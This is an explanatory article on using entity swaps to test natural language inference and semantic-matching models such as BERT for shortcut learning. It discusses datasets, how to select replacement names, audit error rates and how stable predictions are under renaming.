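# Entity swaps and shortcut learning in natural language inference and semantic matching

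## Natural language inference, semantic matching and what a name swap tests

In natural language inference (NLI) and semantic matching, a computer model reads a pair of texts and judges how their meanings relate. In NLI, the model decides whether one text follows from the other; in semantic matching, it decides whether the two mean the same. In an entity swap, a tester replaces a named person, place or organisation with another of the same category, then checks whether the model's answer correctly changes or stays the same.

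In *What's in a Name?* (2020), a team at the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on two news sentences about an executive. In the first, Magner, who is 54 and known as Marge, has been the consumer group's chief operating officer since April 2002 and sits on Facebook's management committee. The second calls her "she" and gives the same facts, except for her age and nickname. BERT correctly classified the two as paraphrases. When the team replaced "Facebook" with "Microsoft" in both sentences, BERT classified them as not paraphrases.

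The real Magner worked for neither company. The Star's *Citigroup names top female exec to run consumer unit* (2003) describes her job in almost the same words and puts her on Citigroup's management committee, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. So the "Facebook" in the supposedly original sentence is probably a substitute too, which would mean the comparison is between two swapped-in names. Both versions are false about Magner, but this doesn't affect the task, which is only to judge whether the two sentences agree with each other.

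### The two tasks and their data

In NLI, a model takes a premise as given and labels a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) defines the label as entailment if the hypothesis is necessarily true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it is necessarily false, and neutral if it is neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs may not be puppies and there may not be a stick.

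Both teams told the people who wrote the hypotheses to use the text and their knowledge of the world. "Necessarily" therefore has its everyday meaning here rather than its strict logical one, and some knowledge about names is legitimate, such as the fact that New York is a city. Knowledge about a name becomes a problem when it determines an answer that should depend on the premise.

The order of the texts matters in NLI. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tasks that became a standard test suite, includes a pair that shows this. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the label is neutral in the other direction, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight.

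Semantic matching has two labels, same meaning and different meaning, and the order of the two sentences should not affect the label. Quora, the question-and-answer site, gives the example of two questions with the same intent, one asking for the most populous American state and the other asking which state has the most people. Semantic matching is closely related to natural language inference, and Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, describe a full paraphrase as entailment in both directions. The literature does not always distinguish the two tasks. *What's in a Name?* classifies the Magner test as natural language inference, although the test uses paraphrase pairs with two labels.

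Four datasets supply most of the material:

- **SNLI**, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, has 570,152 pairs. Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photo caption without the photo and asked for one hypothesis per label. Captions speak of "a man" or "two dogs" and seldom name anybody, so they offer little to swap.
- **MultiNLI** has 433,000 pairs, which Williams and colleagues collected in much the same way. The premises come from ten genres, among them fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents.
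- **MRPC**, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, is the source of the Magner pair. Dolan and Brockett drew 5,801 sentence pairs from online news, and human raters judged 67% of them equivalent.
- **QQP**, Quora Question Pairs, has over 400,000 pairs of questions from the site, each with a label for whether one duplicates the other. Wang and colleagues put the share of non-duplicates at 63%.

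### Where a name picks up associations

BERT's training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words hidden in a very large amount of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, researchers train it further on labelled pairs, such as those in MRPC, to output a label. Users of newer, larger models often skip fine-tuning for a particular task and instead describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples. The model then answers without any change to its weights.

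A model can learn associations with a name during pretraining or fine-tuning. "Obama" often appears near "President" in pretraining text, and in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand pairs, a company's name may happen to appear mostly under one label. Both sources are possible in the Magner case. Microsoft occurs in more than 30 of the fine-tuning pairs and Facebook in none, so anything BERT had associated with "Facebook" must have come from pretraining.

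### Kinds of swap and the answers they call for

A named entity is a particular person, place, organisation or other thing that a text refers to by name. Its entity type is the category it belongs to. Some texts need finer categories than others. New York and Florida are both locations, but if a sentence goes on to mention "the city", only New York fits.

*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) requires each swap to replace an entity with a real one of the same type, such as a person with another person or a city with another city. The replacement must be the same at every mention, and nothing else may change except what grammar requires. The new sentence must be grammatical, but it may be factually false.

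Whether a name swap changes the correct answer depends on where the swap happens. One example is the pair "Anna sold the house to Benjamin" and "Benjamin bought the house from Anna".

| Edit | Text 1 | Text 2 | Semantic matching | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anna sold the house to Benjamin. | Benjamin bought the house from Anna. | same | entailment |
| Entity swap in both texts | Clara sold the house to Benjamin. | Benjamin bought the house from Clara. | same | entailment |
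| Entity swap in one text | Anna sold the house to Benjamin. | Benjamin bought the house from Clara. | different | not entailment |
| Role swap in one text | Anna sold the house to Benjamin. | Anna bought the house from Benjamin. | different | not entailment |

A role swap exchanges two entities within a sentence without introducing a new name, so each takes the other's role and nearly all the words stay the same. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. Some relations are symmetric, so the swap doesn't change the meaning. If Nicole is related to Heather, then Heather is related to Nicole, and the answer should stay the same.

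The table has "not entailment" in two places where a reader might expect "contradiction", because the two sentences may not describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific Ocean and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. Likewise, Anna could have sold the house to Benjamin and bought it back a year later, so both sentences could be true. SNLI reduces the problem by tying both sentences to one photo. Swapped pairs from other sources have no shared photo, so it is often safest to require only that the model stop answering "entailment". Semantic matching avoids the problem because the sentences differ in meaning whether or not they describe the same event.

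Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) name the two kinds of test in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapting the terms from software engineering. An invariance test changes the input without changing the correct answer, so the prediction should stay the same. One example replaces "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both of two questions about whether she will go to jail. A directional test changes the input so that the answer should change in a known way. In their example, one question asks how many people there are in England and the other asks for England's population. Replacing "England" with "Turkey" in the second question means the two are no longer duplicates.

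These tests can run on unlabelled text because they compare predictions with each other or with an answer that the edit itself determines. But *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applies the same tests to prompted models, makes clear that they check the relation between two outputs, which can both be wrong. A model that is wrong before and after a swap passes an invariance test. A useless model that answered "different" to every pair of questions would pass both the Clinton test and the Turkey test. The tests are therefore informative only for a model that also gets ordinary pairs right.

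### Shortcuts

Models that classify ordinary pairs correctly may do so by relying on the wrong features. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout no longer matched the categories, because it had learned the objects' locations and ignored their shapes.

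At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures shows that shape was the intended rule. More test pictures from the same source would not have shown which rule the model had learned, because all three rules give the same answers on them. Only pictures on which the rules give different answers can show that. Geirhos and colleagues call these out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from what the model trained on. An entity swap is an easy way to make such data for text.

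Text datasets often allow shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 pairs in QQP whose two questions contain exactly the same words, and only 20% of these differ in meaning. A model that treats questions with the same words as having the same meaning would be right about most of these pairs, but wrong about the flights to and from Florida. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that popular NLI datasets allowed models to predict the label from one sentence of the pair, which should be impossible. The models could use clues in how people had written the sentences. Researchers call such a clue an annotation artifact, which is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was made and predicts the label without the intended reasoning.

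The problem persists. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a classifier on a popular collection of real and fake news articles, using only the subject field and none of the article text. The classifier scored perfectly because the real and fake articles had no subject labels in common.

A shortcut in this sense has to improve a model's score on the benchmark, so sensitivity to names is not always a shortcut. If "Microsoft" makes BERT more likely to predict "not a paraphrase" but this doesn't improve its score on any dataset, the effect is an error and needs another explanation.

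### Why an answer might change

A single changed answer is not enough to identify its cause. Lee and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms, and the same is true of two failures of one model. A case like Magner's has at least five possible explanations.

One possible cause is a label pattern in the fine-tuning data. If most training pairs containing "Microsoft" were labeled "not a paraphrase", a model could learn to treat the name as evidence against a match, which would improve its accuracy on test pairs from the same source. Its errors on each name should then follow that name's label counts, and a name absent from the fine-tuning data should show no such effect.

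The name may instead carry associations from pretraining, which come from how often words appear together in text (co-occurrence statistics). If a company's name usually appears among words about software, it may fit a sentence about a consumer group less well than a bank's name would, and this may shift the model's internal representation of the whole sentence. This effect does not require labelled pairs, so it could occur even with names that are absent from the fine-tuning data.

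A remembered fact is more specific than an association, because the model treats a particular claim as true. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes instructions for making true statements false with the edit described above, such as replacing "Paris" with "Athens" in "Paris is the capital city of France". Making that replacement throughout an NLI pair turns the hypothesis from true to false, but the premise may support it as much as before. If a model answered "entailed" because it already treated the original hypothesis as true, a tendency known as attestation bias, it is liable to change its answer after the swap.

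The test item may also be at fault, either because the swap changed the correct answer without the tester noticing or because the original label was doubtful. Dolan and Brockett's raters agreed on 84% of pairs, under a standard that the two researchers call relatively loose. The sentences in most pairs labelled "equivalent" in MRPC mostly, but not fully, entail each other. The Magner pair is one of these. Her age and nickname appear in only one sentence, so a strict judge could fairly answer "not a paraphrase", but would give that answer for both Facebook and Microsoft. Doubt about the label therefore weakens the claim that BERT was wrong about Microsoft, but BERT's answers are still inconsistent. Directional tests are more vulnerable to doubtful labels because they depend on the new answer being right.

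Finally, the label may have changed because the pair's score was already close to the threshold the classifier uses to assign labels. If the threshold is 0.5, a pair that scores 0.51 with one name and 0.49 with another gets a different label even though its score barely changed. Any small edit might do the same, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that transposing two neighbouring letters in a question also changed some predictions. In Verma's audit, the classifier's F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.99 to 0.81 when the topics of the news articles changed. After Verma restored the earlier proportion of real to fake articles, it was 0.94. Most of the apparent drop came from the changed mix of articles and a badly placed threshold, though the classifier had also become somewhat worse at telling fake from real. A count of changed labels can similarly combine several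 causes, and these can also act together on a single pair. A weak association with a name may be enough to change the label of a pair that already scored near the threshold.

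## Choosing replacement names that leave the correct answer unchanged

Replacing a name in both texts is a fair invariance test only if the correct answer stays the same. If the swap changes the correct answer, a model that correctly changes its prediction looks unstable, and one that misses the change looks robust. Published methods differ considerably in how carefully they select replacement names.

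### From original pair to swapped pair

A pair from RTE-2, reprinted in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), illustrates the steps. RTE stands for Recognizing Textual Entailment, an older name for NLI and the name of a dataset series that began in the 2000s. The pair's premise describes a public campaign in San Francisco by Mayor Gavin Newsom, the hypothesis is that Newsom is a politician of San Francisco, and the label is entailment.

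The tester first finds the names, usually with a named entity recogniser, a program that marks names in text and gives each a rough category. Recognisers miss some kinds of name more than others. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) put names from different countries into the same news sentences and ran a BERT-based recogniser on them. The recogniser found 99.7% of the words in common American names but 84.2% of those in Vietnamese names. An automatic pipeline will therefore tend to leave the names that recognisers often miss out of the test.

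Next, the tester links all the mentions of each entity. The RTE-2 pair has the full name in both sentences, but a longer text might continue with "Newsom", "the mayor" or "he". Agarwal and colleagues used string matching to replace full names with full names and surnames with surnames. They treated the first word of a name as the first name and the rest as the surname, which they admit is Western-centric. String matching cannot connect "he" or "the mayor" to Newsom, which requires coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Mirkin, Dagan and Padó (2010) analysed entailment pairs in depth in *Assessing the Role of Discourse References in Entailment Inference* and concluded that such links matter for judging them.

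The tester then assigns each entity a type and draws a replacement of the same type that does not already occur in either text. Suppose the premise is that Anna sold the house to Benjamin, and the hypothesis is that Clara sold it to him. The answer is "not entailment", but replacing "Clara" with "Anna" would change it to "entailment". Each entity also needs its own new name. Agarwal and colleagues replaced every person in a test set with a single name, such as "John Smith". This is harmless when the task is to recognise names, but in this NLI pair it would make the seller and the buyer the same person.

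The tester replaces the name at every mention in both texts. The example might become a campaign in Cleveland by Mayor Peter Hall, with the hypothesis that Peter Hall is a politician of Cleveland. The tester then checks articles, verb agreement and pronouns. Replacing "France" with "the Netherlands", for example, requires adding an article. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) avoided most pronoun errors by sorting first names into male, female and neutral groups and drawing each replacement from the same group as the original. They counted a name as male or female if one sex bore it at least twice as often as the other in US records, and as neutral otherwise. Finally, people read a sample of the results.

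### How fine the types need to be

A verb's meaning can depend on the type of thing it applies to. "Anna runs Microsoft" entails "Anna manages Microsoft", but "Anna runs Excel" does not entail "Anna manages Excel". In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) use the verb "run" to explain why they replace organisations only with organisations and software only with software. Their program matches each name to an entry in Freebase, a large database of entities, and assigns it one of 48 types from the FIGER scheme, such as "person", "location" or "food". If the match fails, the entity gets the default type "thing", so unrecognised entities of any kind can replace one another.

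McKenna and colleagues assume that words keep their sense when an entity is replaced by another of the same type, so the label doesn't change. This sometimes fails because there are only 48 types. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same types. In its original example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". One swapped version has the premise "Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris" and the hypothesis "Elon Musk is a politician from Paris", and is still labelled entailment.

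The premise is false, which does not matter, but replacing Texas with Paris could change the correct answer even though both are locations. Texas is a state with an elected governor, whereas the elected head of Paris is a mayor. Paris does have a military governor, but that is an army general, and a reader who thinks of this post could reasonably deny that its holder is a politician. The pair's other swapped version, in which Jan Hus was the Governor of Svaneti, is safer because Svaneti is a region.

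Yan and colleagues divide places into countries, states and cities, which would rule out replacing Texas with Paris. But their examples of states include both Ohio and New Brunswick. New Brunswick is a Canadian province led by a premier, and its lieutenant governor has a largely ceremonial role, so "governor" could still change meaning. No fixed list of types will suit every sentence. A premise about exporting tons of something works with almost any location and any food. McKenna and colleagues' "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" is odd, but it does entail that Helsinki exports Granny Smith.

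Organisations need more specific sub-categories than other types of entity. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in a sentence about withdrawing money from the Bank of America, neither the New York Times nor the Mayo Clinic can replace the bank. They sorted organisations by hand into airlines, banks, corporations, newspapers, political parties, restaurants, sports teams, sports unions, universities and others, and left the "others", such as the United Nations, unchanged. Hand labelling limits how large such a test can be, though each dataset only has to be labelled once.

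### Same type, different answer

Even if the replacement name is of a well-chosen type, it can change the correct answer when the inference depends on a fact about the entity. "Anna was born in Paris" entails "Anna was born in France", given that Paris is in France. If the tester replaces "Paris" with "Athens", another European capital, the entailment no longer holds. Replacing "France" with "Greece" as well would restore it, but the model would then need to know where Athens is, so a wrong answer could come from a gap in knowledge.

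Sometimes the name itself contains the evidence. "Anna works at the Bank of America" entails "Anna works at a bank", and the name alone shows this. If the name is replaced with "Wells Fargo", the reader has to know that Wells Fargo is a bank. Names can also suggest gender. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints a MultiNLI example, labelled entailment, in which the premise is about the tax records of someone called Waters and the hypothesis refers to Waters as "he". If the new surname were "Thatcher", many readers would object to the "he".

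This problem is worse when testers replace ordinary nouns. SNLI has few names, so Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT find and replace things mentioned in both sentences instead. In their example, changing "apple" to "book" in both sentences leaves the answer unchanged, because Mary still receives what John gave her. If the hypothesis had said that Mary received some fruit, the change would have made it false.

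Errors in linking mentions can do similar damage. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) altered passages from two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, to produce 99,094 items in which the passage contradicts what a model probably remembers. Their program replaces every occurrence of a character string and does not resolve coreference. In a passage about the actor David Soul, it replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar", so Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team was called the Amritsar White Sox. The state no longer matched the city, and part of a different entity's name had changed. In another printed example, the new answer is Sri Lanka but the excerpt from the altered passage still has "the Maldives", which is either an error in the table or a failed swap.

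Some of these oddities leave the answer unchanged in question answering but can change the correct label in NLI. For example, the premise "Anna Lee sold the house, and Lee then moved to Oslo" supports the hypothesis "Anna Lee moved to Oslo". If a program replaces only the full name with "Clara Holm", the premise becomes "Clara Holm sold the house, and Lee then moved to Oslo". It no longer supports the hypothesis, which is now "Clara Holm moved to Oslo", so a model that answers "neutral" is right.

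### How much background knowledge may count

Whether the Paris pair was an entailment before the swap depends on how strict the definition is. The RTE datasets, and later SNLI and MultiNLI, used a loose definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise, using common background knowledge, would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009) gives the example of a poll in which several airlines saw their costs grow more than expected. Most people would accept that some companies in the poll reported cost increases, but this does not strictly follow, because the airlines might not have reported them.

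Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the loose definition in 2005. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, they wanted it to specify how much world knowledge an inference may use, and to separate entailment from other inferences, such as what a speaker merely suggests. Poliak quotes them as writing that language systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world". Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should feel natural to untrained people, and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice. The abstract of his talk that year, *Robust Textual Inference*, describes the goal as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires.

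Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find that the field never formally settled the matter but has clearly moved towards Manning's view, as the light instructions for SNLI and MultiNLI show. The RTE guidelines that Poliak reproduces had tried to separate the background knowledge annotators could assume from the knowledge they could not. They let annotators assume that a company has a chief executive and that a country's capital lies in that country. But this distinction is hard to apply. In a pair from RTE-3, the premise describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany and the hypothesis calls him a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true and widely known, but the label is "not entailed".

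In a swap test, this choice determines whether the model or the tester is wrong when an answer changes. If facts about particular places are not allowed, the Paris pair is not an entailment, and a model that accepts it with "Paris" but rejects it with "Athens" is using knowledge it should have ignored. If such facts are allowed, both answers are correct, and the tester is wrong to expect no change. Most large datasets allow them, so a tester who swaps names in these datasets cannot assume that the labels stay correct, and has to remove or relabel the pairs that depend on a fact about one entity.

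Whether changing a name can change the correct answer depends on what the inference rests on. Some inferences rest on logical form alone. "Anna sold the house and Benjamin left" entails "Anna sold the house" because of the word "and", and would do so even with made-up verbs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, test models on problems of this kind, using symbols that have no meaning outside the problem so that remembered content cannot help. For these inferences, any consistent renaming leaves the answer unchanged, provided that different entities keep different names.

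The inference from "Anna sold the house to Benjamin" to "Benjamin bought the house from Anna" depends on the meanings of "sold" and "bought", not on form alone. It stays valid under any name swap that preserves those meanings, and matching entity types is meant to ensure this. The Newsom pair also relies on the general fact that mayors are politicians, which holds for any city. Only knowledge about a particular entity, such as where Paris is, fails to transfer to a new name of the same type. Swap tests can therefore include pairs that require a fair amount of background knowledge without changing their correct labels.

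Some pairs have no agreed answer to preserve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected up to 50 judgements on each of about 500 pairs from five datasets. The judgements on most pairs were consistent with a single answer plus some noise, but on others they clustered around two or more answers, and this pattern predicted held-out judgements. Such pairs are better dropped before swapping, since a change in the model's answer would be hard to call an error.

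### Frequent, rare and invented names

After fixing the entity type, researchers still have to decide how familiar the new name should be. McKenna and colleagues drew replacements from the most common 5% and the least common 5% of entities in a decade of news text, and made another version with placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y". Yan and colleagues used names from elsewhere in the same test set, names from public databases, and random letters with the same length and capitalisation as the original.

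| Replacement | What it controls | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the same dataset | Removes facts about the original entity but keeps names of a familiar kind | Any link between those names and particular labels |
| Frequent real names | Keeps the text close to ordinary news | Strong associations, and remembered facts that may contradict the new premise |
| Rare real names | Reduces what the model can remember about the entity | Unfamiliar spellings, and types that are harder to recognise |
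| Invented names | Removes facts about any real bearer | Strings that may not look like names of the right type |
| Placeholders | Remove the name but state its type | Unnatural text, and an explicit type that the original left implicit |

Swapping in real names removes most memorized statements. Only 0.89% of Cheng and colleagues' swapped hypotheses were statements the model already judged true. But they note that frequent names are more likely to produce a conflict with something the model has memorized, as with Musk and Paris. Researchers can therefore use frequent names to test whether a model can ignore memorized information, or rare names to test how it performs with little of that information available.

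If a model cannot tell that an unfamiliar name is a city, it may misread the whole sentence, and its wrong answer is then weak evidence that it had been relying on facts about the original city. Yan and colleagues trained a recogniser on SQuAD passages and found that it identified 84.4% of the original place names, 43.2% of those from a database and 27.6% of the random strings. For people's names the drop was much smaller, from 75.6% to 60.0% with random strings, so invented names are safer for people than for places. A placeholder such as "location X" avoids the problem by stating the type, but such wording is rare in ordinary text and may itself change the model's answer.

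### What published audits found

Yan and colleagues checked 30 renamed TriviaQA items each for people, places and organisations. Their program chose the right part of the name to replace in 93.3% of the items for people and for places, and in 86.7% for organisations. It then made the replacement correctly in 86.7% of the items for people and 96.7% for each of the other two types. For people, that means two errors in choosing what to replace and four in replacing it, so as few as 24 of the 30 items may have been fully correct. Because the sample is small, even the four replacement errors alone are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

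Cheng and colleagues read 50 swapped items from each of two datasets and judged all of them logically sound. With samples of 50, the true error rate in each dataset could still be as high as about 6%. The result also depends on how strictly they judged the items, and they may have been lenient, since the paper presents "the Governor of Paris" as a model example.

McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise's predicate at random, assumed that the new premise would not entail the hypothesis, and audited the results. The assumption held for 86.6% of the items, while 9.6% were entailments and 3.8% were undecidable. Replacing a predicate is riskier than swapping a name, but the audit shows how often a reasonable assumption about labels can fail.

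The perfect score in *Faithfulness-QA* is the least informative of these results. Ju and colleagues ran four automatic checks on 200 items, and every item passed. No item could have failed two of the checks, that the new name is present and that the passage has changed, because the pipeline had already used those conditions to filter the data. The sample came only from SQuAD, whereas the Amritsar and Maldives examples come from TriviaQA. Ju and colleagues call the checks necessary but not sufficient, because they do not cover naturalness or grammar.

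Their pipeline also discarded 43.3% of the original items, most often because the answer did not match any name the recogniser had found. The remaining items may be easier or harder than the discarded ones, so a fair comparison is between a model's score on the swapped items and its score on the original versions of those items, rather than on the whole benchmark.

A more useful audit would ask people to label the swapped pairs without seeing the old labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's instruction to assume that the first sentence is true suits this task, because many swapped premises are false. The sample should cover each entity type separately, since error rates differ between them. If about 150 sampled items contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%. The error rate limits what the test can detect. If 5% of the swaps change the correct answer, a perfect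 model will appear to fail on 5% of the items.

### Acceptance checklist

Keep a swapped pair if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Do people agree on the label of the original pair?
- Does the inference hold without any fact about the particular entity, and without evidence from the name itself?
- Is the new entity of a type that leaves the verbs, titles and descriptions in the sentence with the same meaning?
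- Is the new name absent from both original texts, and does each entity have a different name?
- Does the new name replace every mention in both texts, including short forms, while leaving other entities' names alone?
- Do the pronouns, articles, verbs and related places still fit?

The whole set can be accepted once readers who have not seen the old labels have checked a sample of each entity type. Their error rate should be reported next to the model's.

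## Measuring how far predictions move when a name is replaced in both texts

Once the swapped pairs are sound, the tester must choose how many names to try on each pair and whether to score the average or the worst result. In the experiment that produced the Magner example, the same model lost either nothing or five points on the same pairs, depending on how the team picked the names.

### Fifty company names for every pair

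*What's in a Name?* uses paraphrase pairs from MRPC, so its results are evidence about semantic matching and not NLI. The team fine-tuned BERT on about 4,000 of these pairs. From the 1,726 test pairs, they kept the 218 in which both sentences name an organisation, using a recogniser to find the names and correcting its output by hand. They then followed these steps:

1. For each pair, draw 50 names at random from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.
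2. Put each name in place of the original at every mention in both sentences, and let BERT classify the result.
3. Compare the 50 answers with the correct label, and keep one version on which BERT did worst and one on which it did best.
4. Collect the worst versions of all the pairs in one dataset and the best versions in another, and score BERT on both.

The team also measured stability, the share of pairs for which BERT gave the same answer under every name tried. Stability was 86.8%, so the answer changed at least once for about 29 of the 218 pairs. In a separate test, the team made ten complete copies of the dataset with randomly chosen names and averaged the scores.

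| Names in the 218 pairs | F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Original names | 84.8 |
| Random names, mean of ten copies | 85.5 |
| Worst of 50 names for each pair | 79.9 |
| Best of 50 names for each pair | 90.0 |

On average, swapping names did not lower the score. The standard deviation across the ten copies was 0.54, so the score with the original names is well within the range that random names produce. The score drops only when someone who knows the correct answers picks the worst name for each pair. Picking the best name raises the score by about as much, and the team later used this in a fix that combines predictions for several names.

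The worst-case score, the best-case score and the stability all reflect the same 29 or so pairs. With only two labels, a pair whose answer varies between names counts as wrong in the worst dataset and right in the best one. The accuracy gap between the two datasets is therefore almost exactly the share of unstable pairs, about 13 points. The F1 gap is smaller, at 10 points, because F1 leaves out the pairs that BERT correctly rejects.

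F1 also makes the scores look better than they are. In MRPC as a whole, 67% of pairs are paraphrases, and a program that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have an F1 of about 80 and a stability of 100%. If the 218 pairs have a similar mix, BERT's worst-case score is no higher than that program's, and its original score is only about five points higher.

### How the number of tries affects stability

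Each additional name is another chance for the answer to change, so stability can only fall as testers try more names. If each replacement independently had a 1% chance of flipping an answer, about 39.5% of pairs would be unstable after 50 replacements (1 − 0.99^50). The 13.2% that the team observed corresponds to a chance of only about 0.28% per replacement. At that rate, about 2.8% of pairs would be unstable after ten replacements and 76% after 500.

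Real flips are not independent, mainly because some pairs flip more easily than others. A pair that scores close to the classifier's threshold may flip under many names, while a pair far from it may never flip. In the extreme case, 13.2% of pairs would flip under half of all names and the rest under none. Stability would then be nearly the same after ten names as after 500, and an average swap would change 6.6% of answers instead of 0.28%.

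Stability after 50 tries is therefore a poor guide to how often a swap changes an answer. With a stability of 86.8%, the share of swaps that change an answer could be anywhere from 0.26%, if each unstable pair flipped once, to 13.2%, if each flipped every time. If half of all names had flipped the answer for each of the 29 unstable pairs, F1 would have varied almost twice as much across the ten random copies as it did, assuming that each pair got its own random name. Most unstable pairs therefore probably have a usual answer, which a minority of names changes.

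Flips could also cluster by name, if some names were harmful in almost any sentence. To look for such names in another task, correcting the grammar of essays, the team searched about 5,000 first names for those that most often made the corrections worse. The ten worst lowered the score by 1 to 1.5 points on the essays used in the search, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on a different set. This suggests that, in that task at least, the names were harmful mainly in particular sentences.

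### What the team checked as possible causes

The team first compared BERT's F1 for each company name with the number of times the name occurs in the fine-tuning data, and found no strong link. BERT scored higher with "Goldman", which occurs in four pairs, and with "Facebook", which occurs in none, than with "Microsoft", which occurs much more often.

This result makes it unlikely that BERT simply handles familiar names better. It does not rule out that BERT links certain names to certain labels, because the team counted how often each name occurs but not which labels it occurs with.

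BERT splits words outside its vocabulary into pieces, so another possible cause was the number of pieces in a name. The team tested this only on grammar correction, where names of one, two, and three or more pieces gave similar scores. Individual pieces did seem to cause errors. BERT splits "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", and the correction model deleted the name from a sentence, perhaps because it treated "In" as an unnecessary preposition.

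The last check replaced BERT with SpanBERT, which is pretrained to fill in whole missing phrases instead of single word pieces. This might have given it better representations of multi-word names. F1 rose from 84.8 to 86.8 on the original pairs, and stability rose from 86.8% to 89.9%, a difference of about seven pairs. The team treats the two stabilities as very similar, which is reasonable because chance could easily produce that difference with 218 pairs.

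None of these checks compared name swaps with other small edits. Some or all of the 29 pairs may have been so close to the threshold that replacing an ordinary word with a synonym would also have flipped them.

### Stability in coreference and question answering

The same team tested BERT on coreference resolution, changing one person's name throughout each of 210 documents. Only 12.9% of the documents kept the same predictions under every name. This is far lower than the figure for paraphrases, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a coreference model makes many decisions about each document and a change in any of them makes the document unstable. If a document involved 14 or 15 independent decisions, each as stable as BERT's answer to a paraphrase pair, about 13% of documents would keep the same predictions. As before, average performance barely changed, with an F1 of 76.5 for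 the original names and 76.4 for random ones.

On SQuAD, where a model answers a question by marking a phrase in a passage, renaming a person mentioned in the question lowered F1 only from 82.0 to 81.9. This test used ten names per question instead of 50, so the model had fewer chances to fail.

Yan and colleagues found that the effect of renaming depends heavily on the dataset. They renamed the person, organisation or place that was the answer to each question, and averaged the scores over five random renamings and three training runs, so their figures describe a typical swap and not the worst one. For BERT, the percentages of answers that exactly matched a correct one were:

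| Dataset | Original names | Names from the same dataset | Names from databases | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

For the first three datasets, people marked the answers in the passages. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, a program paired each question with web text that contained the answer, whether or not the text supported that answer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data learns to rely on names. If the question asks for an author and the text mentions Jack Higgins, the model can choose Higgins without finding any evidence that he wrote the book. Where the text contains no such evidence, a careful reader given only the renamed text couldn't answer either,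 so part of the drop reflects a flaw in the benchmark.

The table's columns help to separate two effects. Losing the facts about the original entity, which happens even with names from the same dataset, lowered BERT's score on TriviaQA by 14.4 points. The unfamiliarity of the database names lowered it by a further 8.6 points. On SQuAD, the first effect lowered the score by 2.5 points and the second did not lower it.

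This distinction may also explain why SpanBERT did better here than in the paraphrase test. On TriviaQA, it scored about the same as RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT, both with the original names and with other names from the dataset. With random letters, SpanBERT scored 51.9 and RoBERTa 35.6. SpanBERT's advantage was in handling unfamiliar strings, and few Fortune 500 names are unfamiliar. A model also has to recognise where a name begins and ends to mark a phrase in a passage, but not to classify a pair of sentences.

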